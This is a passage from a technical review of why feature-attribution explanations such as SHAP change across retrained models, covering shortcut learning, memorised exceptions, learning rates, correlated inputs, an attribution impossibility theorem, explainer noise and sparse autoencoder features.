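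However, gradient starvation alone cannot explain why a network keeps a shortcut when the training data contain exceptions. It weakens the influence of examples that the shortcut gets right, but an exception such as a cow on a beach still strongly influences training because the network gets it wrong.

### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can memorise the individual examples that a shortcut gets wrong and still use the shortcut for the rest. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that large networks tend to learn whichever rule leaves the fewest examples to memorise.

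In a hypothetical training set of 100 cases, 95 follow the shortcut and 5 break it. The intended feature is noisy and gives the wrong answer for 20 cases, 19 that follow the shortcut and 1 that breaks it.

| | Rule that uses the shortcut | Rule that uses the intended feature |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases the rule gets wrong | 5 | 20 |
| The same, counting each exception 19 times | 95 | 38 |
| Cases left for a large model to memorise | 5 | 20 |

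A small model cannot memorise the training examples, so it learns the rule with the lower error. In ordinary training that is the shortcut, which makes 5 errors while the intended feature makes 20. Researchers often try to prevent this by giving more weight to the exceptions, the examples where the shortcut fails. If each exception counts 19 times, the exceptions and the other examples have equal total weight, and the model learns the intended feature because its weighted error is 38, compared with 95 for the shortcut.

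Giving the shortcut's exceptions extra weight in training does not help with a large model, because the model can reach zero training error with either rule by memorising the cases that rule gets wrong. Which rule it learns then depends on the implicit bias of training, which favours solutions with small weights. Each memorised case requires larger weights, so the shortcut, with 5 cases to memorise, needs smaller weights than the intended rule, with 20. Sagawa and colleagues proved that, in a linear model, the squared size of the weights grows with the number of exceptions if the model uses the shortcut, but with the total number of training cases if it uses a noisy intended feature.

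Memorising a training case does not help with new ones. On new data of the same kind, the shortcut rule is right 95% of the time but gets every exception wrong. The intended feature is right 80% of the time, both on the exceptions and on the other cases. The shortcut therefore has higher held-out accuracy here. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for linear regression, where relying on a spurious correlation can improve predictions on data like the training data.

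Sagawa and colleagues tested the argument on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The network had to recognise blond hair, which is much more common among the women in the collection than among the men. They gave the rarer combinations of hair colour and gender extra weight and made the network steadily wider. At each width, they measured the worst-group error, which is the error in the combination with the highest error. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit the training data perfectly had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower.

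Larger networks did worse only in certain conditions. Without the extra weight, worst-group error was high for small and large networks alike. When the researchers instead discarded photographs until all four groups were equal in size, larger networks did better. One large network had a worst-group error of 15.1% after training on 3.4% of the photographs. Larger networks did better because balancing the groups changes how many cases a network has to memorise. With 50 cases that follow the shortcut and 50 that break it, a network using the shortcut would have to memorise 50, while one using the intended feature would still have to memorise only about 20.

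Memorised cases should also have unusual explanations. The linear model of Sagawa and colleagues fits the exceptions using weights on pure noise features. An accurate attribution for one of those five training cases would assign much of the prediction to details that matter for no other case.

### Why large learning rates can help

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained at high rates depended less on shortcuts. Their main data sets paired a simple shortcut with a more complex intended feature, and the shortcut failed to predict the label in between 2.5% and 10% of the training cases. Higher rates gave better accuracy on test data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. This held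 for several architectures, up to rates so high that training began to fail.

Their explanation starts from the same property of cross-entropy that produces gradient starvation. At a high learning rate, the network's scores grow quickly while it still relies on the shortcut. In the earlier example of 95 cases that fit the shortcut and 5 exceptions, the exceptions supply about 13% of the total pull on the weights when the scores are 1. When the scores are 5, the exceptions supply 89%, because the network is confidently wrong about them and the other 95 cases have almost stopped pulling. Large steps driven by those few exceptions can break up the part of the network that detects the shortcut. At a low learning rate, the network is more likely to keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

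Barsbey and colleagues note that overparameterisation often improves generalisation, even when the data contain spurious correlations. This seems to contradict Sagawa and colleagues, but the two experiments differ. Sagawa and colleagues varied model size and gave extra weight to the exceptions, whereas Barsbey and colleagues varied the learning rate and used the ordinary loss. In Sagawa and colleagues' simulations, the intended feature was also much noisier than the shortcut. In Barsbey and colleagues' main data sets, the intended feature always predicted the label, so a network that learned it would have nothing to memorise.

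The results of Shah and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this. Their data also had complex features that were always right and a simple feature that was not, but none of the learning rates they tried, from 0.001 to 0.3, helped. This may be because the noisy cases in their data had values close to the dividing line, so a network that used the simple feature would not at first make the confident mistakes that Barsbey and colleagues' explanation requires.

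The earlier literature also conflicts with this account about simple patterns, though not about memorising. Geirhos and colleagues cite work in which large learning rates led networks to simple patterns, while small rates made it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorise.

The learning rate also changed the explanations. Barsbey and colleagues calculated attributions for networks trained on small colour photographs. At low rates the attributions concentrated on backgrounds, colours and textures, while at high rates they concentrated more on the outlines of objects. Two developers who chose different learning rates could therefore get different explanations even if neither saw any variation between random seeds.

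### Do shortcuts make explanations vary or make them wrong?

Attributions should agree across seeds and highlight the wrong feature if one shortcut is much easier to learn than anything else, but they should change with the seed if several cues are about equally easy. A linear model with two weights shows both patterns. In the earlier example, the two inputs were equal, and two different starting points gave reversed explanations. If the first input is instead ten times as large, with a single training case of (10, 1) and a target of 10, the first weight moves ten times as far as the second at every step.

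| Starting weights | Trained weights | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.4) | (1.04, −0.36) | 10.36 and −0.36 |
| (−0.4, 0.6) | (0.93, 0.73) | 9.27 and 0.73 |

With the same two starts, both explanations now give nearly all the credit to the first input. If that input is a shortcut, the explanations are consistent and correctly describe a model that uses the wrong feature. The second input's small share still depends on the start, and its sign differs between the two.

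Shah and colleagues ran a nearly direct test using two data sets. In one, all the features had five bands, so they were equally simple, and networks with different random starts relied on different features. In the other, one simple but noisy feature accompanied several complex features that were always right. Every network relied on the noisy feature, and the networks made their mistakes on the same cases. Networks trained on either data set scored about 75%, so the two patterns could not be told apart by accuracy. The features were artificial, and the researchers measured reliance by shuffling, without calculating attributions. But shuffling shows which features a model depends on, and an accurate explanation would have to identify the same ones.

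McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentence pairs with the same words but different meanings, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where neither sentence follows from the other, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

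A model that treats shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other would score 0% on such pairs. Some copies did this and others did it much less, so the seed affected how much a model relied on the shortcut. Similarly, the kidney-injury models of D'Amour and colleagues differed between seeds in how much they depended on the time of day. Even a single shortcut can therefore make explanations vary, provided that a better rule is almost as easy to learn.

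Image classifiers look more consistent from one training run to the next. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained five architectures to detect skin cancer. Nearly half of the benign training images contained a coloured patch, but none of the malignant ones did. They then inserted patches into malignant test images. Accuracy on these images ranged from 12% to 42% depending on the architecture, but it varied little across five runs of each architecture, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point.

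All of these networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which may have led repeated runs to similar solutions. But a shared start does not guarantee agreement, because the BERT copies also started from shared pretrained weights and still varied widely.

Le and colleagues also calculated how much of the attribution heatmap for each neuron in the last hidden layer fell on the patch. In one network, switching off the neurons with the highest scores raised accuracy on patched malignant images only from 37% to 40%. Retraining just the final layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 71%, yet the average score of the neurons in use hardly changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. The network had learned both the patch and the signs of cancer, and the weights in the final layer determined which affected the diagnosis. A neuron's heatmap shows where it responds, but not how much the diagnosis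 depends on that response.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on attributions. It introduces OSCAR, a method that compares three models. In the CelebA experiment, one model learned hair colour from photographs in which blond hair almost perfectly matched gender, another learned it from more balanced photographs, and a third learned to predict gender. For each model, the researchers divided every photograph into small regions, ranked the regions by attribution, and took each region's median rank over the test set. They then measured how closely the first model's ranking matched the gender model's, after removing whatever the balanced model's ranking could explain.

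The correlation was 0.96 for one architecture and 0.85 for another, and it stayed high when the researchers retrained the models with new seeds. The correlation fell as they added training photographs that broke the link between hair colour and gender. This suggests that a strong shortcut affects attributions consistently.

The result is weaker evidence of stable explanations than it first appears. Achara and colleagues acknowledge that attribution maps can vary with the seed, and they took medians over about 1,000 images partly to smooth out this variation. The explanation of a single photograph could therefore change a lot while the median stayed the same. They also retrained all three models for each comparison, so the first model and the gender model could both have shifted to different regions without changing the correlation between them.

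Overall, the evidence supports the distinction between one dominant shortcut and several equally easy cues, although the best test of it used artificial data. The distinction also helps interpret the results from the Bank of England's credit models, where repayment status ranked first in some networks and last in others. Several interchangeable cues could produce that pattern, but a single dominant shortcut would not. The differences in settings between the networks could also produce it.

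Stability is therefore not evidence of a sound decision rule. Shah and colleagues' networks all relied on the same feature even when it was noisy and better ones were available. Their other networks relied on different features, all of them valid, so instability does not prove that a rule is bad either. A lender that retrains its model ten times and sees the same top feature each time has learned that its training procedure is consistent. To find out whether the feature is a shortcut, the lender has to test the model on cases where relying on that feature would give the wrong answer.

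### Whether attributions reveal an unknown shortcut

Even a stable and accurate explanation helps only if someone recognises the shortcut in it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising which hospital had taken them, for example from a metal token in the image. A heatmap that highlighted the token would make most radiologists suspicious. But Achara and colleagues point out that networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot say which features reveal it. A heatmap of that shortcut would highlight ordinary brain tissue.

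In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that verifiably relied on an artefact in the images, and tested whether explanations would reveal it to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods they tested, which included feature attributions, were ineffective at this, especially for artefacts that were hard to see, such as a slight background blur. Attributions also sometimes pointed to an artefact that the model did not use.

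The more successful methods can confirm or reject a suspected shortcut, but someone has to suspect it first. OSCAR requires a label for the possible shortcut, such as gender, to train its comparison models. Le and colleagues needed outlines of the coloured patches to score their neurons.

### An experiment that would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would vary how much easier the shortcut is to learn than the next-best cue. Researchers could start with the Waterbirds photographs that Sagawa and colleagues used, in which 95% of the birds appear against a matching background of land or water. They could add a coloured mark that predicts the type of bird as well as the background does, and vary its visibility from faint to obvious. At some level of visibility, the mark and the background should be about equally easy to learn. At each level, they would train perhaps 50 networks that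 differ only in their seed, and repeat the procedure at several network widths and learning rates, with and without pretrained weights.

Researchers would then calculate attributions for the same held-out photographs in every network. They would report top-k overlap as well as rank correlation, because leftover weights can lower the correlation even when the main feature is stable. They would also swap the marks and backgrounds between photographs to measure what each network used, since otherwise they could not tell a change in the model from noise in the explanation method.

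If shortcuts govern stability, explanations should agree when the mark is faint, because the background dominates, and when the mark is obvious. They should disagree most when the mark is moderately visible, whatever the width of the network. If spare parameters are the main cause, the disagreement should depend mostly on the network's width and little on the mark's visibility.

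## Rival views: correlated inputs and the explanation method itself

Explanations can also change for reasons that have little to do with network size or shortcuts. If two inputs carry the same information, the data cannot show which one a model should use. The explanation method can also add its own variation or error.

### Two identical inputs

Suppose a data set contains the same column twice, and the target is always twice its value. A model predicts w₁ × (input 1) + w₂ × (input 2). A training case with value x requires

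w₁x + w₂x = 2x

so the weights must add up to 2, whatever x is (unless it is zero). A million cases impose the same single condition as one case. The weights (1.5, 0.5) fit all of them, and so do (0.5, 1.5).

In the earlier example with a single training case, adding a case with inputs (1, 0) settled the weights. Here the two inputs are always equal, so no such case can occur. More data of this kind will never settle the weights, and held-out data cannot distinguish the models either. With two weights and a million cases, the model is not overparameterised in the usual sense, yet its explanations are just as arbitrary. If the column averages 1, then for a case with value 3, SHAP gives the two inputs scores of 3 and 1 under the first set of weights, and 1 and 3 under the second. The scores add up to 4 in both models, but the split between the inputs differs.

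Real inputs are more often near-copies. Take two inputs with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and let the target be their sum. The best weights are now (1, 1), and enough data would reveal them. The weights (1 + δ, 1 − δ) add a mean squared error of

2δ²(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.98, the weights (1.5, 0.5) add an error of 0.01, which is 0.25% of the target's variance. With no correlation, the same weights would add 25% of the variance. Strong correlation therefore lets a model favour the wrong input with very little added error. It also slows training, because at a correlation of 0.98 gradient descent corrects the difference between the two weights 99 times more slowly than it corrects their sum.

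The conditional version of SHAP gives two exact copies of an input equal scores whatever the weights are, but with near-copies it only shrinks the gap between the scores. Suppose both inputs are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.98, and both are 2 above their average. The weights (1.5, 0.5) then give conditional scores of 2.02 and 1.98, and the weights (0.5, 1.5) give the reverse. The scores are nearly equal, but the inputs would still swap ranks if retraining changed the weights from the first pair to the second.

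### The impossibility theorem

*The Attribution Impossibility* generalises the example to a theorem about feature rankings. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature A above feature B whenever the model's attribution for A is larger. It is stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it orders every pair of features without ties. According to the theorem, no ranking can have all three properties if, for any two features A and B in the same correlated group, one model gives A the larger attribution and another gives B the larger attribution. The paper calls this condition the Rashomon property.

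The proof is short. Suppose a ranking is complete, so it puts either A or B first, say A. If it is also stable, it puts A first for every model, including the one that gives B the larger attribution, so the ranking is not faithful for that model.

The proof does not depend on how many parameters the models have. But the Rashomon property already assumes the disagreement between models that needs explaining, so the more substantial task is to show when the property holds. The paper argues mainly from symmetry. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model gives another model with the same expected error and the opposite attributions. A random training procedure with no built-in preference should then produce each ordering of the two features half the time. The paper lists three exceptions: uncorrelated features, procedures that always return the same model,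 and procedures that favour certain features by design.

Two uncorrelated features that matter equally can exchange roles, but only when their attributions are close, because a large imbalance between them would noticeably raise the error. When the features are correlated, a large imbalance can occur without noticeably raising the error.

The paper also says that the ranking of symmetric features would remain a coin flip with infinite data. This is true for exact copies, but for near-copies it depends on the training procedure. Linear regression with unlimited data would give both inputs in the example above a weight of 1 every time, so they would tie.

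### Correlation and similar importance

Experiments on boosted trees show that correlation alone is not enough to make feature rankings unstable. The researchers trained 50 models on data from 569 breast tumours, each described by 30 measurements. For each pair of features, they calculated a flip rate, which is how often retraining reverses the pair's order of importance and cannot exceed about 50%. Two measures of tumour size, perimeter and area, had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important than the other. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. A borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much.

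When correlated features matter about equally, the reasons given to individuals can change from one model to another. One study simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on the model.

Correlated inputs make explanations unstable only when training also involves some chance variation. When the researchers turned off the random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 boosted-tree models gave identical rankings whatever the seed. The instability returned when they kept the seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80% of the data. A developer who sees no variation between seeds may therefore still see the explanation change after retraining the model on new data.

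### A survey of 77 data sets

To find out how common the problem is, the researchers trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public data sets and examined every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They called a data set unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. Of the 77 data sets, 71 had correlated pairs and 52 (68%) were unstable. When the researchers repeated the test on eight of the data sets with different tree depths and learning rates, the share that was unstable ranged from 50% to 75%.

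According to the paper's introduction, the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the data sets. But that figure includes every data set with at least one unstable pair of features anywhere in the ranking, which is a weaker finding. Instability appeared in 35% of data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the rest, partly because data sets with more features have more pairs that could be unstable. Ten features form 45 pairs, while 100 form 4,950.

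The paper treats 68% as a lower bound, because a sample of 20 models will often miss a pair whose true flip rate is slightly above 10%. But a pair whose true rate is below 10% can also exceed the threshold by chance. If 5% of all possible models would reverse a pair, a sample of 20 has about an 8% chance of containing three or more that do, and a large data set can have many such pairs. The survey is good evidence that some reordering among correlated features is normal, but it provides little evidence about how often the leading feature changes, and it did not include neural networks.

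### Differences between kinds of model

*The Attribution Impossibility* also estimates how unequally a single model treats two interchangeable features. It divides the larger attribution by the smaller.

| Kind of model | Predicted ratio | Ratio at a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1 / (1 − ρ²) | 5.3 |
| Lasso | Infinite | Infinite |
| Random forest | Approaches 1 as trees are added | About 1 |
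| Neural network | No general formula | Unknown |

A random forest averages many independently grown trees, so chance differences in which correlated feature each tree uses cancel out. In a boosted model, each tree builds on the earlier ones, so an early reliance on one feature can persist. Lasso, which is linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, often keeps one of several correlated features and drops the others.

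These predictions are much less secure than the theorem. The researchers wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The core theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, but the ratio for boosted trees also needs axioms about trees, such as that a feature's attribution is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. Lean can confirm that the ratio follows from these axioms, but not that real trees satisfy them. In the models of breast tumours, the attribution per split, which should be constant under that axiom, varied by about 35% of its average for trees with one split and by 66% for trees six levels deep.

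Measurements support this caution. At a correlation of 0.9, trees with one split used the dominant feature 2.0 times as often as the others, and trees three levels deep used it 1.3 times as often, well short of the predicted 5.3. The paper describes its formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

The entry for Lasso cannot be right in general. If two inputs with a correlation of 0.5 contribute equally to the target, the best Lasso solution under a moderate penalty keeps both and gives them equal weights, so the ratio is 1. Lasso easily drops one of two features when they are nearly identical, or when one looks better by chance in a small sample.

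Comparing neural networks with boosted trees is more useful for deciding between the rival causes. On the breast-tumour data, as reported earlier, 87% of feature pairs had an unstable order in networks and 37% in boosted trees. Both kinds of model had the same correlated inputs. Correlation may be necessary for much of this instability, but it cannot explain why the networks had more than twice as many unstable pairs. That difference must come from the models, their training or the way the researchers calculated the explanations.

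### Random variation from the explainer

To test the explanation method, the researchers ran SHAP 20 times on one fixed network. They used KernelSHAP, a general-purpose estimator that fills in unknown features with values from a background sample, a small set of rows drawn from the data. When each run used a new background sample of 50 rows, 11% of the feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%. With 200 rows, 4% did. Noise from the explainer was therefore far too small to explain the 87% of pairs that were unstable across networks. The order of perimeter and area never changed in these reruns, although it had a flip rate of 40% across networks.

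Noise matters most when two features have similar scores. Suppose two independent inputs both have a weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and their exact SHAP values are 0.6 and 0.5. A background sample of 100 rows estimates each input's average with a standard error of 0.1, so the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 0.14. About 24% of runs will rank the features in the wrong order, compared with about 8% for a sample of 400 rows.

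Hwang and colleagues applied their two-seed method to three data sets. They trained several kinds of trees and neural networks and explained them with KernelSHAP, using background samples of 50 or 100 rows. Most of the variation in the explanations came from the models on the two small data sets, which covered 988 credit applicants and 392 people tested for diabetes, but from the explainer on a census data set of 45,960 people. The explanations generally varied more for neural networks than for trees.

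This pattern makes sense if a larger data set leads different training runs to more similar models. It also suggests that the census data contain few exact duplicates of the kind described above, since more data would not have helped with those. But the data sets differ in many other ways, so size may not be the only reason. The model seed also affected the tuning of each model's settings, so the variation from the models includes differences in those settings as well as in the starting weights.

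The explainer's large share on the census data is partly a result of how the researchers ran it. The data have only eight features, so the software could go through all 256 subsets. Most of the noise must therefore have come from the background samples, and a larger sample would have reduced it. The researchers could also have used an exact method for the tree models, but they chose a single estimator to keep the comparison between models fair. They acknowledge that they did not vary the size of the background sample.

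The amount of disagreement depended on the measure. The scores often changed little from run to run, while the top three features changed considerably. Among the credit applicants, one feature was clearly the most important and the next few had almost equal scores, so slight noise was enough to reorder them. Confident predictions did not guarantee a stable ranking. When a model gave a probability above 90% or below 10%, the scores varied less but were also smaller, so features with similar scores still changed places.

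### Attributions that follow brightness

An explanation method can also be wrong in the same way every time. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attributions highlight the parts of an image that are relevant to the task or the parts that stand out. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos, so it was a useful shortcut. In a second version it appeared on half of each, and in a third on none.

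The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. They scored 0.92 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.79 on test images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. If attributions show what a network has learned, these networks' attributions should have given the watermark much more importance than the other networks' did.

Networks that had learned with the watermark as a shortcut gave the watermarked area only slightly more importance than networks for which it had been irrelevant. With all five attribution methods, the area typically received about twice the image's average importance when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. This was true even of networks that had never seen a watermark in training. The watermark's presence explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the area's importance, depending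 on the method, while its role in training, as a shortcut or irrelevant, explained at most 3%.

The researchers then reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about equally well. But three of the five methods now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present, one of them only for networks that had seen watermarks in training. This is probably because these methods multiply a pixel's value by a measure of the network's sensitivity to it. That in effect compares each pixel with zero, as multiplying a linear model's weight by its input does. If black is coded as zero, a black pixel gets a score near zero however much the network relies on it.

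This effect does not make explanations unstable. A bright watermark stays the same when a network is retrained with a different seed, so the explanation method assigns it importance every time. The effect could even make explanations look more stable than they should, by producing similar heatmaps for networks that rely on different features.

Clark and colleagues tested one type of convolutional network and left every attribution method at its default settings. They also did not directly measure how much each network's output depended on the watermark. A network may respond to a watermark that is irrelevant to the task, for example to subtract it from the picture underneath, and an attribution that highlighted the watermark would then be correct. But the accuracy results show that the networks trained with the shortcut relied on it in a way that hurt their predictions, and their attributions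 barely differed from those of networks trained on balanced data. This casts some doubt on the heatmap evidence in the previous section. Achara and colleagues' comparison is less affected because they subtracted the pattern found in a model trained on more balanced data, which would remove most effects of brightness.

### Why model capacity still matters

Even exact SHAP values may reveal very little about a flexible model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) assume a person already knows the kind of model and its prediction for one case. Many models of that kind could have made the same prediction. By their definition, an explanation is informative if it narrows down what the model could predict for other cases.

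They proved that the marginal version of SHAP is completely uninformative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth, and informative for trees whose depth has a known limit. Suppose a model uses only age and income, and SHAP explains its prediction for a person aged 50 with an income of 30,000. SHAP combines the age of 50 with other people's incomes, and the income of 30,000 with other people's ages. The scores therefore depend only on the model's output for people who share this person's age or income, and on its average output. A deep enough tree can put each person in the data who shares neither in a separate small box that avoids both that age and that income. It can then predict anything for those people without changing the explanation. A tree of limited depth cannot do this. With three levels, for example, it has at most eight different outputs, so changing some predictions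 means changing others.

Capacity matters here because if a model can vary freely between data points, its explanation for one case does not constrain its behaviour elsewhere. Two retrained models could give identical explanations for one person and still disagree about most others. Günther and colleagues assumed that the SHAP values are exact, so sampling noise does not affect the result.

They also studied two inputs that are always equal, where SHAP is uninformative even for simple functions that are constant on the squares of a fixed grid. SHAP's scores depend on combinations in which the two inputs differ. These combinations never occur, so the model's outputs for them can change without affecting any real prediction. Limiting a model's complexity therefore does not make SHAP informative when inputs are exact duplicates.

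The result also shows how duplicated inputs and spare capacity can work together. Correlation determines which combinations of inputs are missing from the data, and capacity determines how much models can differ on those combinations. In the linear example with two identical columns, models that fit the data can differ only by a multiple of (input 1 − input 2). A flexible network could add

(input 1 − input 2) × g(input 1, input 2)

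to its prediction, where g is any function the network can represent. The extra term is zero for every real case, yet it can shift SHAP values in a different way for each person. A more flexible model can therefore make the same correlation more harmful.

These theorems concern the functions a model class contains, not the ones training usually finds. A training procedure with a strong implicit bias might never produce the strange trees in the proof. Capacity here also depends on more than the number of parameters. The paper proves that gradient explanations are informative for functions whose slope is limited and cannot change too quickly, and a large network can compute such a function.

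### Explanations of a network's inner workings

Researchers who explain a network by its internal parts instead of its inputs have run into similar problems. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They found 85 different subnetworks that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and on average more than 500 ways to interpret each one as a set of logical steps. The network never changed, so retraining cannot be why there were so many explanations, although their number rose steeply when the researchers made such networks larger.

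Sparse autoencoders are themselves small networks, trained to break down a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of them on the same language model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. For the language model Llama 3 8B, the two autoencoders shared only 30% of their 131,000 features. The overlap was larger for autoencoders with fewer features and grew with longer training.

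A sparse autoencoder is an explanation method that is itself trained, so changing its seed can change the explanation even when the language model stays the same. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that good performance did not guarantee the same features. In one set-up, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although the autoencoders already reproduced the language model's activity almost as well as the one trained on all 500 million.

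### How to separate the causes

Researchers can measure how much of the variation comes from retraining by changing the training seed while keeping the explained cases, the explainer's seed and the background sample the same. In a linear model, a shared background sample gives every retrained model the same estimate of each feature's average, so any difference between their scores comes from the weights. Researchers can measure the explainer's contribution by changing only its seed on one trained network, then repeating the test on several others in case the first was unusual.

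Neither test would detect the problem that Clark and colleagues found, because an error that occurs every time produces no variation. Detecting it requires a comparison with networks trained on data in which the suspect feature is irrelevant. If the feature's attributions are just as large in those networks, its attributions in the original network are not evidence that the network relies on it.

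The effect of duplicated inputs is harder to isolate, because doing so requires changing the data. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports an experiment with boosted trees on artificial data, which had 20 features in four groups of five. As the correlation within each group rose from 0.1 to 0.95, the order of features in the same group became steadily less stable. At a correlation of 0.9, retraining reversed pairs within a group 48% of the time and pairs from different groups less than 2% of the time. This is strong evidence that correlation causes instability in boosted trees, but the experiment did not include neural networks.

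With real data, researchers could test whether correlated inputs make explanations unstable by adding an exact copy of a feature that ranks consistently. The copy adds no information about the target. If the feature and its copy then change places between seeds while their combined score and the other features' scores stay steady, duplication is responsible for the change. Keeping only one feature from each correlated group is a more obvious test, but it also removes information and makes the network's first layer smaller, so a gain in stability could have several causes.

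Instability that remains among uncorrelated features of clearly different importance must have another source. The breast-tumour data suggest that neural networks have some of this instability. By the paper's grouping, about 301 of the 435 feature pairs lie within a correlated group, yet 380 pairs were unstable in the networks, so at least 79 unstable pairs joined features from different groups. These 79 pairs are a reason to run the experiment on networks, but they can't replace it, because some of the features may be moderately correlated or similar in importance, and each network had its own split into training and test data.

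## Do larger models give less stable explanations?

The breast-tumour data suggest that something besides correlated inputs makes neural networks' explanations unstable, and the networks' many parameters are an obvious possible cause. Most of the relevant experiments compare networks with simpler models such as logistic regression. Networks differ from these models in much more than size, so finding that their explanations are less stable would not show that explanations become less stable as a network grows. Few experiments vary only the size of a network.

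### Networks and models with a single best solution

For the credit-card study, Kumar and colleagues trained a network for every combination of four seeds, three hidden-layer sizes, three learning rates, two optimisers and two lengths of training. They measured how much each pair of networks differed, on average, in SHAP values and in predictions. They rescaled both differences into similarity indices and used a regression to estimate how much each change of settings lowered them. The intercept, the level before any change of settings, was 52.8 for explanations and 73.9 for predictions. They concluded that networks tend to give similar predictions but different explanations.

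These two numbers are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the researchers scaled each index separately:

similarity = 100 × (largest difference − this pair's difference) / (largest difference − smallest difference)

If the smallest difference is 0, the typical one is 0.26 and the largest is 1, the typical pair scores 74. If the largest difference came from one odd network, and removing that network halves it, the typical pair's score falls to 48, although the pair itself has not changed. The intercept also estimates the score for two networks with the same settings and seed, which should be almost identical and score close to 100.

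Changing the seed also had mixed effects. On the credit data, a new seed lowered the similarity of explanations by 3.9 points and that of predictions by 8.3. For networks that predicted share returns before the 2007–08 crisis, the similarity of explanations fell more than that of predictions, by 6.4 points compared with 3.9 for one architecture and 8.0 compared with 1.2 for another.

The disagreement over repayment status is more striking. It ranked first in a third of the accurate networks and last in another third. The paper says only that it ranked inputs by effect size. If it used signed averages, an input whose strong effect was positive in some networks and negative in others would appear at both ends of the ranking. That would still be a serious disagreement, but it would not mean that a third of the networks ignored repayment status.

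Kumar and colleagues suggest that having many parameters may leave a network without a unique solution. But their networks were small, with hidden layers of 4, 10 or 20 units. Even with three hidden layers of 20 units, a network with their 23 inputs has only about 1,300 parameters, and they had 24,000 customers to train on. Pairs of networks with different hidden-layer sizes gave explanations that were 3.7 points less similar, but this does not show whether two large networks agree less than two small ones.

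Logistic regression gave consistent explanations on the same data. This was almost inevitable, because it has a single best solution for a given penalty on the weights, and the researchers varied only the penalty and the software routine used to find that solution.

The same applies to an earlier comparison by Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*. They retrained several kinds of network and a support vector machine, an older type of classifier whose training also has a single best solution. They then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two models an explanation came from, and defined

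consistency = 1 − 2 × |classifier's accuracy − 0.5|

Consistency ranges from 0, when the classifier is always right, to 1, when it can only guess. With SHAP, the support vector machine scored 0.94 on handwritten digits. Single networks scored between 0 and 0.07 on the digits and 0.33 on chest X-rays.

Watson and colleagues found no real link between a network's size or depth and its consistency. They included ResNet18, a large image-classification network, specifically to test an overparameterised model, and it scored 0. GaborNet, a much smaller network, also scored 0. Because both have the minimum score, the measure cannot show which is less stable. The measure is also very sensitive. Suppose one network always gives a corner pixel a score of 0.001 and a retrained copy always gives it 0.002. The classifier could identify the source every time from that pixel, so consistency would be 0 even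 if all the other scores were identical.

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained text classifiers on material such as film reviews and hospital notes, using ten random seeds for each. On average, 40–60% of the most important words differed between seeds. They mainly measured importance using attention, the weight a network gives each word internally, but saw similar patterns with two other explanation methods. They did not test simpler models or vary network size.

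### Networks and trees

Boosted trees and random forests are a fairer comparison, because chance affects their training too. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) predicted whether medical supplies were shipped by air or surface transport. They trained logistic regression, two tree ensembles and three networks, and compared SHAP rankings of the 47 inputs across 20 runs.

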